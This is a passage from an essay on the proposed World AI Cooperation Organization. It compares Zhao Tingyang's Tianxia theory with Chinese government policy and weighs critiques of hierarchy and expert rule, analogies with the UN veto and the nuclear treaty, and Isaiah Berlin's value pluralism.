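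Under the agreement, the Council will sort WAICO's members into payment classes modelled on those of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail, and may take their level of development into account. It can also accept money from companies, individuals and other governments, as long as the gifts don't distort WAICO's aims. If most members paid little and China covered the rest, equal votes might not mean much in practice. The Council hasn't yet set how much each member owes, so it's unclear how likely this is.

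The rules of procedure are also still to come, so we don't know what powers the Council's elected chairperson will have. The members' duties are unclear too. Magliveras mentions that members must pay contributions, but describes no inspections, penalties or limits on what a member may build. For now, a company in a member state could train a dangerous model without breaking any WAICO rule. He thinks WAICO could later issue binding principles without a new treaty. A member that disliked them could leave with a year's notice.

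### How WAICO compares with fourteen others

A month before the signing, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, tried to measure how the planned organisation differed from existing ones. They scored fifteen prominent AI governance instruments and bodies, each from a public document. One score, for formalisation, counts how many of five things a body has: a budget, a secretariat, voting rules, a published charter and a clear definition of membership. Another runs from 0 for a closed club to 1 for a body open to every state.

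The most interesting score measures what a body cares about. The researchers gave each document 0, 0.5 or 1 for its emphasis on various principles, then combined five of them:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A document could get +2.0, for example, with full marks for sovereignty, development and openness and half marks for rights and safety. The lowest possible score is −2, and the highest is +3. These are the results for eight of the fifteen:

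| Instrument or body | Orientation | Breadth of membership | Formalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| BRICS statement on AI | +2.0 | 0.40 | 1 |
| China's 2023 initiative | +1.5 | 1.00 | 1 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | +1.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| UN Dialogue and scientific panel | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| Global Partnership on AI | −1.0 | 0.50 | 4 |
| Council of Europe convention | −1.5 | 0.40 | 4 |
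| EU AI Act | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |

The BRICS countries, a group of large emerging economies that includes China, share WAICO's emphasis on sovereignty and development, but their membership is closed. UNESCO and the other UN bodies are open to all but give more weight to rights. Guey and colleagues conclude that only WAICO and China's 2023 initiative combine universal membership with a strong emphasis on sovereignty and development. The 2023 initiative is a declaration, so WAICO would be the first organisation to combine the two.

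The formula adds the marks for three principles and subtracts the marks for two, so a document that gave full weight to all five would score +1. UNESCO's +1.0 might therefore only mean that its recommendation endorses nearly everything. If we instead average the marks on each side before subtracting, UNESCO scores between 0 and +0.33, the UN Dialogue and panel between −0.33 and 0, and WAICO between +0.5 and +0.67, depending on how the marks divide. WAICO still scores higher than both, so the contrast doesn't depend on the formula's imbalance.

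The scores depend on the researchers' judgment of how much a document emphasises each principle, and the researchers have not yet tested whether independent readers would give the same marks. Four of the five work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, which makes an independent check more valuable but is not a reason to reject the scores. They also scored WAICO from early announcements and some of its rivals from negotiated law, and governments can be generous in an announcement because it commits them to little.

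The formalisation score of 1 out of 5 is probably out of date. WAICO now has a public charter, voting rules and a defined membership, which would raise its score to at least 3. It would score 5 if a secretariat and a budget count before they are operational.

Guey and colleagues also made three predictions, and the agreement and membership list now allow a first check. They correctly expected members to come mostly from developing countries and the agreement to set no political conditions for joining. They also expected little overlap with the Global Partnership on AI, whose founders made shared democratic values part of its identity. The overlap is small, but Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to both, so at least a few governments don't think they have to choose between them.

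### Where the philosophy and the policy differ

| | Zhao | Chinese government policy |
|---|---|---|
| Highest political unit | The world | The sovereign state |
| Who can overrule a state | A world authority, on matters that affect all of humanity | Nobody, unless the state has agreed to it |
| Who belongs | Every people | Every state that wants to join |
| Who should gain from AI | Everybody, or the change is no improvement | Everybody, through voluntary cooperation |
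| How to limit dangerous AI | A world authority that binds every developer | National laws, and global rules made by consensus |

The second row matters most. Suppose a laboratory is training a model that most foreign experts think could escape its developers' control, but the laboratory's own government disagrees. Under Zhao's world sovereignty, an authority above that government could stop the training. Under the official Chinese principles, other countries could complain, offer technical help or try to negotiate, but the government would be within its rights to keep refusing. Zhao criticises the UN for being mostly a forum for national interests, while the Chinese government wants the UN at the centre partly because it is made up of sovereign states.

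Beijing has an obvious reason to prefer its own version. China has some of the world's leading AI laboratories, so a world authority with real powers would want to inspect them early on. An authority that could overrule governments for the good of humanity might also examine how those governments treat their citizens. Non-interference protects the Chinese government from both. Zhao's philosophy would have been an awkward choice if the government had only wanted to justify its existing policy.

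The two are closer on who should benefit. A country that shares AI with others and gains from their progress would satisfy Zhao's Confucian improvement, and Chinese officials make a similar case for WAICO. The organisation's open membership also resembles the principle of no outside. But WAICO has no rule against projects from which one member gains nothing. Its members are also states, whereas Zhao starts from all the world's peoples.

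Both Xi and Zhao want humans to stay in control of AI, but Xi is much more hopeful about the technology. Khodachek and Leksyutina describe a government plan to have AI devices and agents in about 70% of key areas of Chinese life by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. The plan is compatible with a ban on superintelligence, but a country so dependent on AI would find it harder to switch off a dangerous system, which is one of Zhao's worries. Xi also wants humanity's common values to shape AI, whereas Zhao told the Tsinghua forum that an AI aligned with human values could become dangerous by imitating us.

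A defender of Zhao might reply that a Tianxia system has to begin with willing states, as the Zhou alliance did, and that WAICO could be a first step. This is possible, since governments that work together for decades may come to trust a common institution enough to give it more power, as Morgenthau hoped. But European governments, which have gone furthest in doing so, agreed early on to a court whose rulings bind them. WAICO's founders have so far agreed mainly to cooperate on projects each of them already wants.

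### Supporters and critics

Some of the clearest evidence against the Tianxia reading comes from an admirer of Chinese policy. In *What Does Xi Jinping's Landmark AI Speech Mean for the Global South?*, Powell calls Xi's vision "Digital Westphalia", after the 1648 peace treaties often treated as the origin of the system of sovereign states that Zhao wants to move beyond. Powell, an adjunct professor in Australia who also writes for a Chinese news site, thinks American companies keep poorer countries dependent by charging them for closed systems. China offers them cheap, open models that they can adapt, along with training and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. The philosophical roots he identifies are Daoist, and he doesn't mention Tianxia.

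Powell is right that a poor country has more control over a model it can download than over one it can only rent. He is less convincing when he treats Chinese supply as the end of dependence, because a country also needs chips, data centres and people to maintain them. If one supplier provides all of these, the country depends on it, wherever that supplier is based.

ASPI's critic in The Strategist sees the same offer as a bid for influence. The critic argues that China promotes openness because it is behind and needs foreign chips, research and talent, and that it wants other countries to adopt rules that ignore political rights. The critic also finds it hypocritical for Xi to complain about overstretched national security when China restricts its own exports of rare earths. Beijing's motives are probably mixed, as the critic suspects. But a country with hardly any compute can still benefit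 from a self-interested offer, and Ikenberry argues that powerful states accept rules because doing so serves their interests.

Basu has a more specific theory of how the influence would work. He expects China to use WAICO to agree on positions with friendly governments before taking them to the UN, where the group can act together. Guey and colleagues, who are more sympathetic to WAICO, largely agree and call it "a caucus with an address". With 38 members, the caucus would be about a fifth of the UN's membership, too few to win a vote in the General Assembly but enough to shape a text that most countries don't feel strongly about.

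Dozens of developing countries have signed up to WAICO since May, when Basu could still write that they had not backed China's new institutions. His other observation has held up better. He wrote that these governments accept Chinese technology and training without adopting China's whole view of how to govern AI, and that they keep dealing with the EU and the United States.

Standards may spread without a vote. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organisation, argues in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) that institutions that train officials and coordinate research gradually shape what counts as good practice. In the same collection, Veronika Blablová suggests that the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) mostly houses work that China already does with individual countries, and that Chinese norms are more likely to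 spread through software than through official documents.

Suppose a health ministry sends ten officials to a WAICO course in Shanghai. They learn to test medical AI with Chinese methods, and back home they buy a Chinese system because it is cheap and passes the tests they know. Two years later the ministry writes its national standard around those tests. Nobody has interfered in the country's affairs, and it could have chosen differently at every step, but a rival supplier now has to meet a standard that suits its Chinese competitor.

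Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, expect this kind of process to raise costs for American companies. It would be a form of hegemony, like that of the household with the only snowplough, and is compatible with formal equality between states. Basu points out that the United States did something similar with the internet when it promoted rules that reflected its values and helped its companies. The critics may well be right about influence, but they describe a familiar order, in which a great power sets many of the rules for states that remain legally independent.

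China's influence also has limits. The economist Alicia García Herrero notes in the CEIAS collection that anyone can download, run and adapt an open model, so its maker can't charge much for it. This openness also limits political pressure, because a ministry that has a copy can keep using it after a quarrel with Beijing. As another reason for caution, ASPI's critic notes that few countries supported the treaty on weapons in outer space that China and Russia proposed in 2008 and revised in 2014.

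### The South China Sea

Others judge the rhetoric by what China does elsewhere. In *Rethinking Tianxia and Global Governance in 2025*, an essay on the SOAS China Institute's blog, Tang Meng Kit (2025) hears echoes of Tianxia in Xi's speeches and notes that some people already call China's proposals for governing AI and cyberspace "digital Tianxia". But Tang points out that Chinese patrols were issuing sharp warnings to Philippine ships in the South China Sea a few weeks after Xi launched the Global Governance Initiative and promised to reject power politics. Beijing has described its artificial islands there as "marine reserves of harmony". In the essay, a Southeast Asian diplomat says the initiative sometimes looks like "hegemonism in multilateral drag", which many of China's neighbours also suspect.

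This conduct fits neither Zhao's theory nor the official principles very well. Under Zhao's relational rationality, China would reduce its neighbours' hostility before pressing its own claims. In its official principles, China promises small states equal treatment under international law. In 2016 an international tribunal ruled that China had no legal basis for its claim to historic rights over most of the sea. China had refused to take part, and it rejected the ruling.

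Chinese officials would answer that they are upholding sovereignty by defending their own territory. This shows a weakness in the principle, because a rule that every state is supreme within its borders can't settle an argument about where the borders are. Vietnam has also been building up islands in the disputed area, as Tang notes, so China isn't the only country that talks about stewardship while strengthening its position.

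It is harder to say how much of this applies to AI. Vietnam, Malaysia and Brunei all have claims in the South China Sea that conflict with China's, but all three have joined WAICO, so they don't seem to treat the dispute as decisive. They may see training and cheap software as a separate deal in which they have little to lose. The comparison would matter more if WAICO's Council ever outvoted China on something Beijing cared about. China's response in 2016 is a reason to doubt that it would comply, though defying an organisation it had founded, in front of members it had recruited, would probably harm it more than rejecting a tribunal whose authority it never accepted.

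## Is Tianxia thinking hierarchical?

Xu, a liberal historian in Shanghai who would like to revive the idea of Tianxia, says that neighbouring countries react with "a fear born of history" when Chinese people talk about it. The neighbours remember an empire that put itself at the centre and them at the edges. Their fear matters for AI because a world authority would have to decide whose laboratories to monitor and whose assurances to believe. If the order behind that authority ranked peoples, the ranking could influence those decisions.

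Zhao says that he has taken the hierarchy out of Tianxia, yet Şahin (2021), in *Tianxia (All-Under-Heaven)*, describes the same theory as a plan to replace anarchy with hierarchy. They use the word differently. Şahin means that a world institution would stand above states, which would keep their autonomy but become its sub-units, while Zhao means that no member would rank above another. Both can be true, just as a football referee has authority over both teams without placing either above the other. The Zhou centre was more like a referee who also played for one side, since it was a state with its own land and the largest army.

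Critics make at least four charges, and each needs its own evidence. For example, an order could have a Chinese centre and still let ordinary people vote, or have no national centre and leave decisions to experts.

### A Chinese centre

The most common charge runs roughly as follows:

1. Historically, Tianxia had a state at its centre, and that state ruled China.
2. The centre ranked other peoples by how close they were to it.
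3. Zhao does not explain how his world institution would stay independent of the strongest states.
4. China is the strong state most likely to claim the role, so a revived Tianxia would probably put China back in the centre.

Xu supports the first two premises by describing three circles. Emperors ruled the inner circle directly through officials and the border regions indirectly through vassals and tribal chiefs. They expected countries further away to send tribute. Zarrow adds that whichever state claimed to speak for Tianxia also defined it, and that emperors liked to quote Mencius's claim that the people cannot have two kings, just as heaven cannot have two suns.

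In "The 'Tianxia Trope'" (2015), the political scientist June Teufel Dreyer defines the Tianxia system as a China-centred relationship "among unequals" that follows Confucian principles of benevolence. *China's Tianxia*, a short excerpt from her work, mentions that Xi Jinping has referred to Tianxia in speeches and that some people hope a supreme, benevolent arbiter could bring harmony. William Callahan argues in "Chinese Visions of World Order" (2008) that Zhao's system would be a new hegemony that updates the old empire's hierarchy for this century.

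Defenders of the old order say that the weaker states accepted their rank willingly. Looking at this from the periphery, Hun Joon Kim calls it a myth in "Will IR Theory with Chinese Characteristics be a Powerful Alternative?" (2016) and argues that the smaller states submitted because of China's power. Hui (2018), in *When Anti-Eurocentrism Becomes Sinocentrism*, cites a historian of Vietnam who similarly concluded that Vietnamese kings acknowledged China as their superior so that it would not intervene in their affairs. A king who sent tribute to prevent an invasion would have gone through the same ceremony as one who admired the emperor, so the ceremony is weak evidence of consent.

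Zhao gave his fullest answers in November 2019 at the Free University of Berlin, at a meeting with philosophers who had read the German edition of *All under Heaven*. According to *Berlin debates*, the Chinese record of the meeting by Zhao, Feger and colleagues, Ralph Weber of the University of Basel said that Zhao's book never openly calls on China to lead the future order, but that its whole set-up points that way. Zhao told another speaker that Tianxia comes from Chinese philosophy but does not belong to China. He said its author could just as well have come from Liechtenstein or Brazil, and that if the system ever existed, everyone would have to own it together.

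Some historical evidence supports separating the ideas from the country. According to Hui, the Korean court saw itself as the new centre of Confucian civilisation after the Manchus conquered China in the seventeenth century, and the later Nguyen court in Vietnam prided itself on being closer than China to the Tang dynasty's model. Both courts kept the Confucian standard and used it to deny China's rank.

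Zhao seems to be right about his own text. Even Zarrow, who remains sceptical of the theory, says the charge of covering for Chinese expansion fits some other writers on Tianxia but clearly not Zhao. The third premise still stands, though. Somebody would have to pay the inspectors, train the staff and provide the computers, and the United States and China could do so most easily. Zhao's theory allows no state to own the centre, but he has not supplied the rules needed to stop one from acquiring it.

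The charge of hierarchy is stronger against political uses of Tianxia. In a hostile review, *Why "All Under Heaven" is Wrong*, Hopwood-Phillips (2025), who runs a consultancy in Singapore, argues that Xi has turned Tianxia into state ideology, and cites slogans such as "all under heaven as one family". Şahin notes that Beijing does not officially claim Tianxia as a foreign policy aim. The documents on AI fit Şahin's account better, since they mostly defend sovereignty. Still, the slogan "one family" fits poorly with the government's promise of equality between states, because parents usually have authority over their children.

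### Rule by the wise

Stefan Gosepath, a philosopher at the Free University, raised a different problem in *Berlin debates*. Confucian thinkers assume that a ruler knows what is best for the people, as a father does for his family. They think the ruler should listen to the people, but much as a father listens to small children. Gosepath argued that if people know too little to govern themselves, they also know too little to tell whether the ruler governs well. If they know enough to judge him, it is unclear why they should obey him.

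Zhao agreed that hierarchy was a serious fault in Confucian ethics. He also told Hans Feger, who chaired the meeting, that China had suffered many disasters because its philosophy lacked a concept of autonomy, the idea that people can set rules for themselves. He said Chinese philosophers should import the concept.

But Zhao is reluctant to let people act on their autonomy when they vote. He would give experts the last word, roughly because people want far more than the world can supply, they need far fewer things than they want, and knowledge is a better guide to those needs than public opinion is. He compared this to a school, where teachers try to pass on what is worth knowing, which may not be what the pupils want to learn. He said that if the world followed the wishes of the majority, it would end in exhaustion and ruin.

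The voting rules in his smart democracy follow from this. Jizi, the sage Zhao draws on, gave one vote each to the ruler, the ministers and the people, and one to each of two kinds of divination. If both divinations were unfavourable, a proposal failed even if the ruler, ministers and people all supported it. In Zhao's version, the committees of scientists and humanities scholars get the votes that Jizi gave to divination.

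Walter Pfannkuche of the University of Kassel points out that the justification for such rules is circular. Ideally, rules are legitimate because everyone agrees to them. Since that is impossible, majority agreement might have to do. But majorities make mistakes, so Zhao instead tests whether the rules express the people's "hearts", meaning that they are good for everyone and everyone would accept them. This returns to the unanimous agreement already ruled out as impossible.

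Zhao accepted that his argument was circular and replied that philosophical theories probably cannot avoid circles. But this circle could do practical harm, because if the people's hearts can differ from their votes, someone has to say what is in their hearts, and no one can check that claim by counting votes.

Zhao has a better defence than this. He told the meeting that he trusts neither political authority, which can turn into dictatorship, nor democracy as it now works. He also pointed out that no existing constitution has had the consent of everyone who lives under it. Democracies already let unelected experts overrule majorities, as when a constitutional court strikes down a popular law. But an elected parliament can usually amend the constitution or change how judges are appointed. Zhao wants the committees to be free from government and party control, and he has not said how the public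 could remove a committee that abused its veto. So this charge holds against his own proposal, whether or not any of the experts are Chinese.

The debate over equality and human rights raises the same worry about who judges. Christian Neuhäuser of the Technical University of Dortmund asked how Tianxia would recognise each person's equal moral standing and whether this included equal rights. Zhao proposed what he calls prepaid human rights, under which everyone receives all human rights at birth, as if on credit, but a person who violates someone else's right forfeits the same right. He thinks this restores a balance between rights and duties. He argued that, on the usual view, a murderer who serves seven years in prison has exchanged those years for another person's whole life.

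Most legal systems accept part of this, since they take away a kidnapper's liberty. But they also guarantee some rights, such as a fair trial, whatever the accused has done, partly because the authorities may have the wrong person. Zhao's rule makes rights depend on good conduct, which gives a lot of power to whoever assesses that conduct. A government could accuse an official of having denied others a fair trial and then refuse her one. If the accusation was false, she would have no trial in which to disprove it.

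Zhao warned that equality for everyone in everything could bring about the "heat death" of civilisation, and he compared too much enthusiasm for equality to a sweet poison. But hardly anyone defends equality in everything, and Neuhäuser had asked about something much narrower, the equal right to a hearing, which people can have even if their incomes and talents are very different.

### People who want to stay out

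Callahan's other objection is to the principle of no outside. If the political world includes everyone, it includes people who do not want to join. A system that recognises no outsiders can treat these people only as members who have not yet understood the benefits or as members who are breaking the rules, so it will tend to convert or coerce them.

The Dzungars, a Mongol people of Central Asia, are the worst case. The Qing dynasty fought them from 1690 and destroyed their state in the 1750s. Zarrow doubts that they ever accepted the Qing emperor's claim to Tianxia, and asks what distinctions really disappeared once the empire absorbed their land. Hui cites the historian Peter Perdue, who calls the conquest a genocide. The Qing justified it by saying the Dzungars had "turned their back on civilization".

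Other peoples managed to stay out. Zarrow says that Koreans and Vietnamese hardly thought of themselves as insiders, despite their close contact with China, and worked hard to maintain their borders. Hui adds that they adopted many Chinese practices to protect their independence and wrote their own histories to record it. In 1382 a Japanese prince wrote to the Ming court that the world belonged to the world and not to a single ruler. Zhao believes something similar, but the prince was explaining why Japan would not submit.

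Hopwood-Phillips gives an example that may persuade Chinese readers more than any of these. In the twentieth century, Japan offered its neighbours a "Greater East Asia Co-Prosperity Sphere", a shared order under Japanese leadership that resembled Tianxia in some ways, and China refused to join. The conduct of Japan's army made the offer much worse, but most Chinese people would not have welcomed even a gentler version.

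Zhao answers that his system would attract members, as he says the Zhou did, instead of conquering them. Members would also keep their beliefs and control their own domestic affairs. Tianxia would therefore be much less threatening than the Qing army was.

The difficulty is that world sovereignty would cover so much. Zhao's list of world-level problems includes peace, nuclear weapons, climate, energy, AI, genetic technology, the internet, finance and human rights (Zhao and colleagues). A people with no say over these would lose much of what independence now means. Voluntary membership also probably conflicts with Zhao's idea of a world with no outside. If a country could stay out and build dangerous AI, the system would fail at the task that justified it, but making the country join would absorb its people against their will.

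Pfannkuche suggested a partial remedy: letting minorities move freely and live under their own regional laws. In the published exchange, Zhao answers his other questions but not this one. The Zhou let people move between sub-states, which helps someone who is unhappy with a local ruler but not someone who objects to the system itself. If the world institution turned despotic, people would have nowhere else to go.

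So this charge holds against Zhao's text as well. But not every shared rule amounts to absorption. A country that had to obey one ban on dangerous AI, but kept its language, laws and government, would not suffer anything like the fate of the Dzungars. The worry grows as countries have to obey more shared rules.

### The picture of imperial history

Zhao's account of the past does a lot of work for him, because it suggests that an inclusive order is possible. The charge against it is as follows:

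1. Zhao uses Chinese history as evidence that people can live together without treating anyone as foreign.
2. That history was full of wars, and Chinese officials often described foreigners as inferior.
3. So the evidence fails. Worse, a theorist who overlooks domination in the old order may also overlook it in a new one.

Hui gives the most detailed evidence for the second premise. She mainly criticizes David Kang, an American scholar who argues that China, Korea, Vietnam and Japan lived in a fairly peaceful hierarchy from 1368 to 1841. Kang lists six major wars in the region but counts only two as wars between "Sinicized states", countries shaped by Chinese culture. He leaves out wars such as the Manchu invasions of Korea and the conquest of the Dzungars because one side was nomadic. A chronology that Kang draws on, published by the Chinese army's press, lists 831 campaigns in the same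 period, nearly two a year. Many were presumably small, but the figure does not suggest a pacifist empire.

Hui argues that Kang's account makes the region look peaceful by leaving out the people whom the Chinese called barbarians. She quotes an old official history that describes the Xiongnu, a steppe people, as having "human faces and animal hearts". Officials who believed this did not have to extend benevolence to the Xiongnu, and could see a punitive war as a duty.

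Zhao has a good reply to much of this. He told the Berlin meeting that the Tianxia system ended in 221 BC, long before the Ming and Qing dynasties, and that Western scholars confuse it with the later tribute system. On that view, the fate of the Dzungars is evidence about the Qing empire, not the Zhou model. Zarrow objects that Zhao is inconsistent, because he also describes later Chinese institutions in terms of Tianxia and says that the principle of "no outside" still shaped the Chinese view of the world. If the later dynasties' openness to foreigners counts as evidence for his theory, their wars with foreigners should be considered too.

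Zhao points out that foreigners could become legitimate rulers of China, as the Mongols and Manchus did. Xu makes the related point that the line between Chinese and barbarian was cultural, so people could cross it by learning. But Zarrow replies that the boundary still existed, even if it shifted. A golf club that admits anyone who learns its manners is more open than one that admits only certain families, but its members still decide which manners count. The line was also harder to cross than Zhao suggests. He writes that only the Song and Yuan dynasties restricted intermarriage, but Zarrow notes that Qing prohibitions lasted into the twentieth century.

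The Zhou period is not much help here, given its long decline. When Sun Xiangchen, a philosopher at Fudan University, objected that even the early Zhou lasted just 275 years and left thin records, Zhao replied that what happened under the Zhou matters little to his theory. He said he had invented the theory himself, from a concept the Zhou created.

This is candid, but it defends the theory by giving up most of the evidence for it. The charge therefore holds against Zhao's historical chapters, and more strongly against officials who present China as peaceful by nature. It does not weaken his argument that some dangers are too large for any one state, because that argument does not depend on the history of the Zhou.

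### Dropping the centre

Xu accepts more of the criticism than Zhao does. He writes that the old empire spread through "violence, subjugation, and enslavement" as well as culture, and that any plan to restore a China-centred hierarchy is reactionary and wishful. His New Tianxia keeps the old concern for what is good for everyone but removes the centre and the ranks. States would be equal and independent, and no civilisation would set the standard for the rest.

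What Xu calls a universal civilisation would still limit what states may do. He describes it as an "overlapping consensus", the philosopher John Rawls's term for people supporting the same principle for different reasons. A Buddhist, a Muslim and an atheist might all oppose letting a machine start a war, for instance, without agreeing on why life is valuable. Xu thinks the world as a whole can share only a minimal ethics of this kind, while a single country needs more in common. He also applies the idea inside China, where he criticises the dominance of the Han majority and argues for more real autonomy in minority regions.

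In *Whither Chinese IR?* (2022; IR is international relations), Sinan Chu doubts that Xu's Tianxia has really given up its centre. Chu accepts that Xu sincerely opposes ethnocentrism but finds two arguments in his work that do not fit together. One is that nationalism causes wars, so the world needs Tianxia. The other is that China lost its identity when the West forced nationalism on it, so China needs Tianxia back. The second argument gives people elsewhere no reason to care, yet it supplies the only historical evidence for the first. In both, China appears as a single, peaceful civilisation that has lasted for thousands of years and now has a remedy for everyone. Chu calls this standpoint the "Sinocentric subject". Even the promise to give up the centre reflects this standpoint, because only a country that could be the centre can renounce it.

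Some of Xu's statements support this reading. He calls China a global nation that carries Hegel's "world spirit" and must take responsibility for the world. His model for governing different peoples together is the Qing empire, which destroyed the Dzungars. Chu asks whether ethnic minorities in China, or people in Korea and Vietnam, would want to join a project described this way, which is a reasonable test for a theory meant to include them.

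But arguing from a Chinese standpoint does not give China a higher rank in the institutions. The rules could give Vietnam and China equal votes, whatever the founders wrote about China. The overlapping consensus is a bigger problem. Suppose most countries believe it forbids a certain kind of AI training, and one country disagrees. If that country can refuse to comply, nobody outranks it, but the consensus does not bind it. If it cannot refuse, somebody has decided what the consensus contains, and the system has a centre again. On the more natural reading of Xu, states can refuse, so he avoids hierarchy by giving up the authority that made Tianxia different from an ordinary dialogue between governments. Chu similarly complains that the institutions founded after 1945 already seek consensus among nations.

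### Defending the hierarchy

In *Just Hierarchy* (2020), Daniel Bell and Wang Pei instead argue that ranks between states can be good if the strong have duties and the weak benefit. They reason that calling states equal does not remove the enormous differences in their power, and can let strong states avoid the extra responsibilities that power ought to bring. An open hierarchy could attach duties to that power. In their view, it would be just if both sides gained, and more stable if people on both sides came to see the relationship as a shared project and not only as a trade. Bell and Wang suggest that China could lead such an order in East Asia while the United States led one elsewhere.

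Inequality between countries is hard to deny in AI, where one country has most of the computing power. The leader also seems to owe the others something, perhaps free safety tools or early warning of dangerous capabilities. A formally equal treaty might not require this, because it could give the United States no more obligations than Togo.

The usual objection is that the strong would judge their own conduct. Suppose a leading state gives a smaller partner medical AI worth 10 units to the partner, and in return the partner stores its data with the leader and depends on its systems. The partner puts the harm from this dependence at 15, so it is 5 worse off. The leader puts the harm at only 5 and concludes that the partner has gained 5. The partner stays because leaving would mean rebuilding its hospitals' software at a cost of 20. The leader can then cite the partner's continued membership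 as proof that the hierarchy is just, although it shows only that leaving would be worse for the partner than staying.

An outside judge could settle the disagreement. But if the judge can overrule the leader, the leader is no longer at the top on that question, and the arrangement starts to look like the rule of law with heavier duties for the powerful. If the judge can't, the outcome depends on the leader's conscience. Hopwood-Phillips applies this point to Beijing. In his reading, China promises never to be immoral, but it doesn't promise never to dominate, and it decides for itself what counts as immoral.

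A lasting lead in AI would make the leading state's conscience less reliable. In *Berlin debates*, Gosepath worries about a member strong enough to dominate the others for a long time and skilled enough to make them accept it. Zhao agreed that this was dangerous, but took comfort in the weakness of all humans, which he thinks is why they need morality and were able to develop it. If he is right, a state made invulnerable by AI would have lost its main reason to behave well, and a hierarchy that relied on its sense of duty would be weakest when other states most needed it.

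Bell and Wang's proposal could still improve on a hierarchy that nobody admits to. It would at least need an independent way to measure whether the weak were benefiting, and leaving would have to be easy enough that the weak could threaten to do it.

### Ranks in the rival orders

The liberal and realist orders also have hierarchies. Hui recalls that members of the European "international society" of the nineteenth century treated one another with courtesy but felt entitled to bring civilisation to everybody else, by force if necessary. Its successors are much more equal, at least formally.

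The UN Charter declares all members equal but gives five of them a veto in the Security Council. The Council decides what counts as a threat to peace, and the other 188 members have to carry out its binding decisions. The five cannot pass a decision by themselves, because it needs nine of the fifteen votes, so seven of the ten elected members can also block one. But each of the five can protect itself and its allies from any binding decision, and none can lose the veto without agreeing to it. The usual defence of the veto is that the United States and the Soviet Union would not have joined without it. Since 2022 the General Assembly has held a debate whenever one of the five uses its veto, where that member is expected to explain its vote but does not have to change it.

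The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is close to the bargain that Bell and Wang describe. It recognises the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967, and the other members promise never to get one. In return, the five share civilian technology and must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but all five still have nuclear weapons. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had carried out nuclear tests, sued all nine nuclear-armed states for failing to pursue disarmament. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, and in 2016 the court dismissed those three cases without deciding whether the countries had met their obligations. An AI treaty that let today's leading developers continue and stopped everyone else would create the same two classes, and the lower one would probably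 have the same trouble making the upper one keep its promises.

American leadership is less formal, and it has treated countries very differently. France left NATO's integrated military command in 1966 and made the alliance move its headquarters out of Paris, yet remained an ally. In 1954, the CIA helped overthrow Guatemala's elected government, whose policies Washington disliked. With AI, the United States interprets the common good largely through its export controls. These can also bind foreign companies whose products contain enough American technology, and although governments are free to object, few can replace the chips.

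A bargain between great powers may involve no hierarchy in the strict sense, because the two sides need not claim authority over anyone else, but it can still harm third parties. At Munich in 1938, Britain, France, Germany and Italy agreed to hand part of Czechoslovakia to Germany and excluded the Czechoslovak government from the negotiations. The American and Chinese talks on AI have involved nothing like this so far, but other countries would have to live with whatever risks the two accepted.

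| Order | Who interprets the common good? | Who can refuse a decision? | Who can leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao's Tianxia | A world institution, with expert vetoes | States, on domestic matters only | Nobody, if there is no outside |
| Xu's New Tianxia | All civilisations, by consensus | Probably any state | Probably any state |
| Bell and Wang's just hierarchy | Mainly the leading state | The leader, and others at a price | Depends on the cost |
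| UN Security Council | Nine of fifteen members, if none of the five objects | The five, by veto | The Charter has no procedure |
| Nuclear treaty | The five, for their own duties, and inspectors for the rest | In practice, the five | Any member, with three months' notice |
| American leadership | Mainly Washington | Allies, at a price | Allies more easily than others |
| US–China bargain | The two governments | Either of the two | Either of the two |

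Judged by these answers, Tianxia stands out for letting no country leave and for not specifying how its top institution would work, rather than for having a hierarchy. The veto and the nuclear treaty are unfair, but their rules are public, so a small country can at least name the promise that a large one has broken. The Marshall Islands lost in court, but it could base its case on an article of the treaty. A country wronged by Zhao's world institution would not yet know which rule to cite or where to take its complaint.

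Letting states withdraw freely from AI agreements is also risky. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. If a developer could train a dangerous model within a few months, a three-month notice period would protect hardly anyone. It may therefore make sense to bar states from withdrawing from a few rules about catastrophic risks, but let them leave anything else, such as a common programme on medical AI or education, whenever they like. Zhao's division between world and national sovereignty would allow this if he cut his list down to the problems that one country can inflict on all the others, and if the states that have to stay could also vote on what goes on the list.

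## Which order leaves most room for different values?

If states had to obey only a short list of rules about catastrophic risks, each society could settle everything else in its own way. How much room this would leave for different values depends on who makes those decisions within each society, and on whether societies can keep their own ways once they all use the same few AI models.

### What value pluralism means

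In "Two Concepts of Liberty" (1958), the British philosopher Isaiah Berlin, the best-known defender of value pluralism, attacked the old belief that all good things fit together, so that a wise enough person could work out the one best way to live. Berlin thought that liberty, equality, justice and mercy are all genuine goods and that they often conflict. A judge who lets a young thief off with a warning may be right to do so, but she still gives up some justice for the sake of mercy.

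Berlin's pluralism differs from relativism, the view that values hold only for the people or culture that accepts them. For a relativist, two societies that disagree about honour are like two people who prefer different drinks, and there is nothing more to discuss. Berlin thought we can understand why ancient Athenians cared so much about courage and public life, even if we would hate to live as they did, because we recognise these as things a human being could reasonably want. He also thought we could not understand some conduct, such as torturing people for fun, in this way. A pluralist can therefore condemn a foreign practice, while a relativist has trouble explaining what the condemnation would mean.

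Tolerance is different again because it is a way of behaving, not a view about values. A king who is certain that his religion is the only true one may still tolerate others because persecution takes a lot of effort. If AI made it easy to find and silence dissenters, he would no longer have a reason to tolerate them. A pluralist king still would, because he thinks something valuable is lost when a way of life disappears.

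The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Berlin's account is ambiguous in many places, and philosophers still disagree about its political consequences. Berlin thought it supported personal liberty, because if nobody can rank all good lives on one scale, no official is entitled to choose one for everybody. John Gray, a later British philosopher, replied that some illiberal societies achieve real goods, such as close communities, that liberal ones tend to lose. He thought pluralists should look for terms on which different regimes can live together in peace, without expecting them all to become liberal.

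### Different countries or different people

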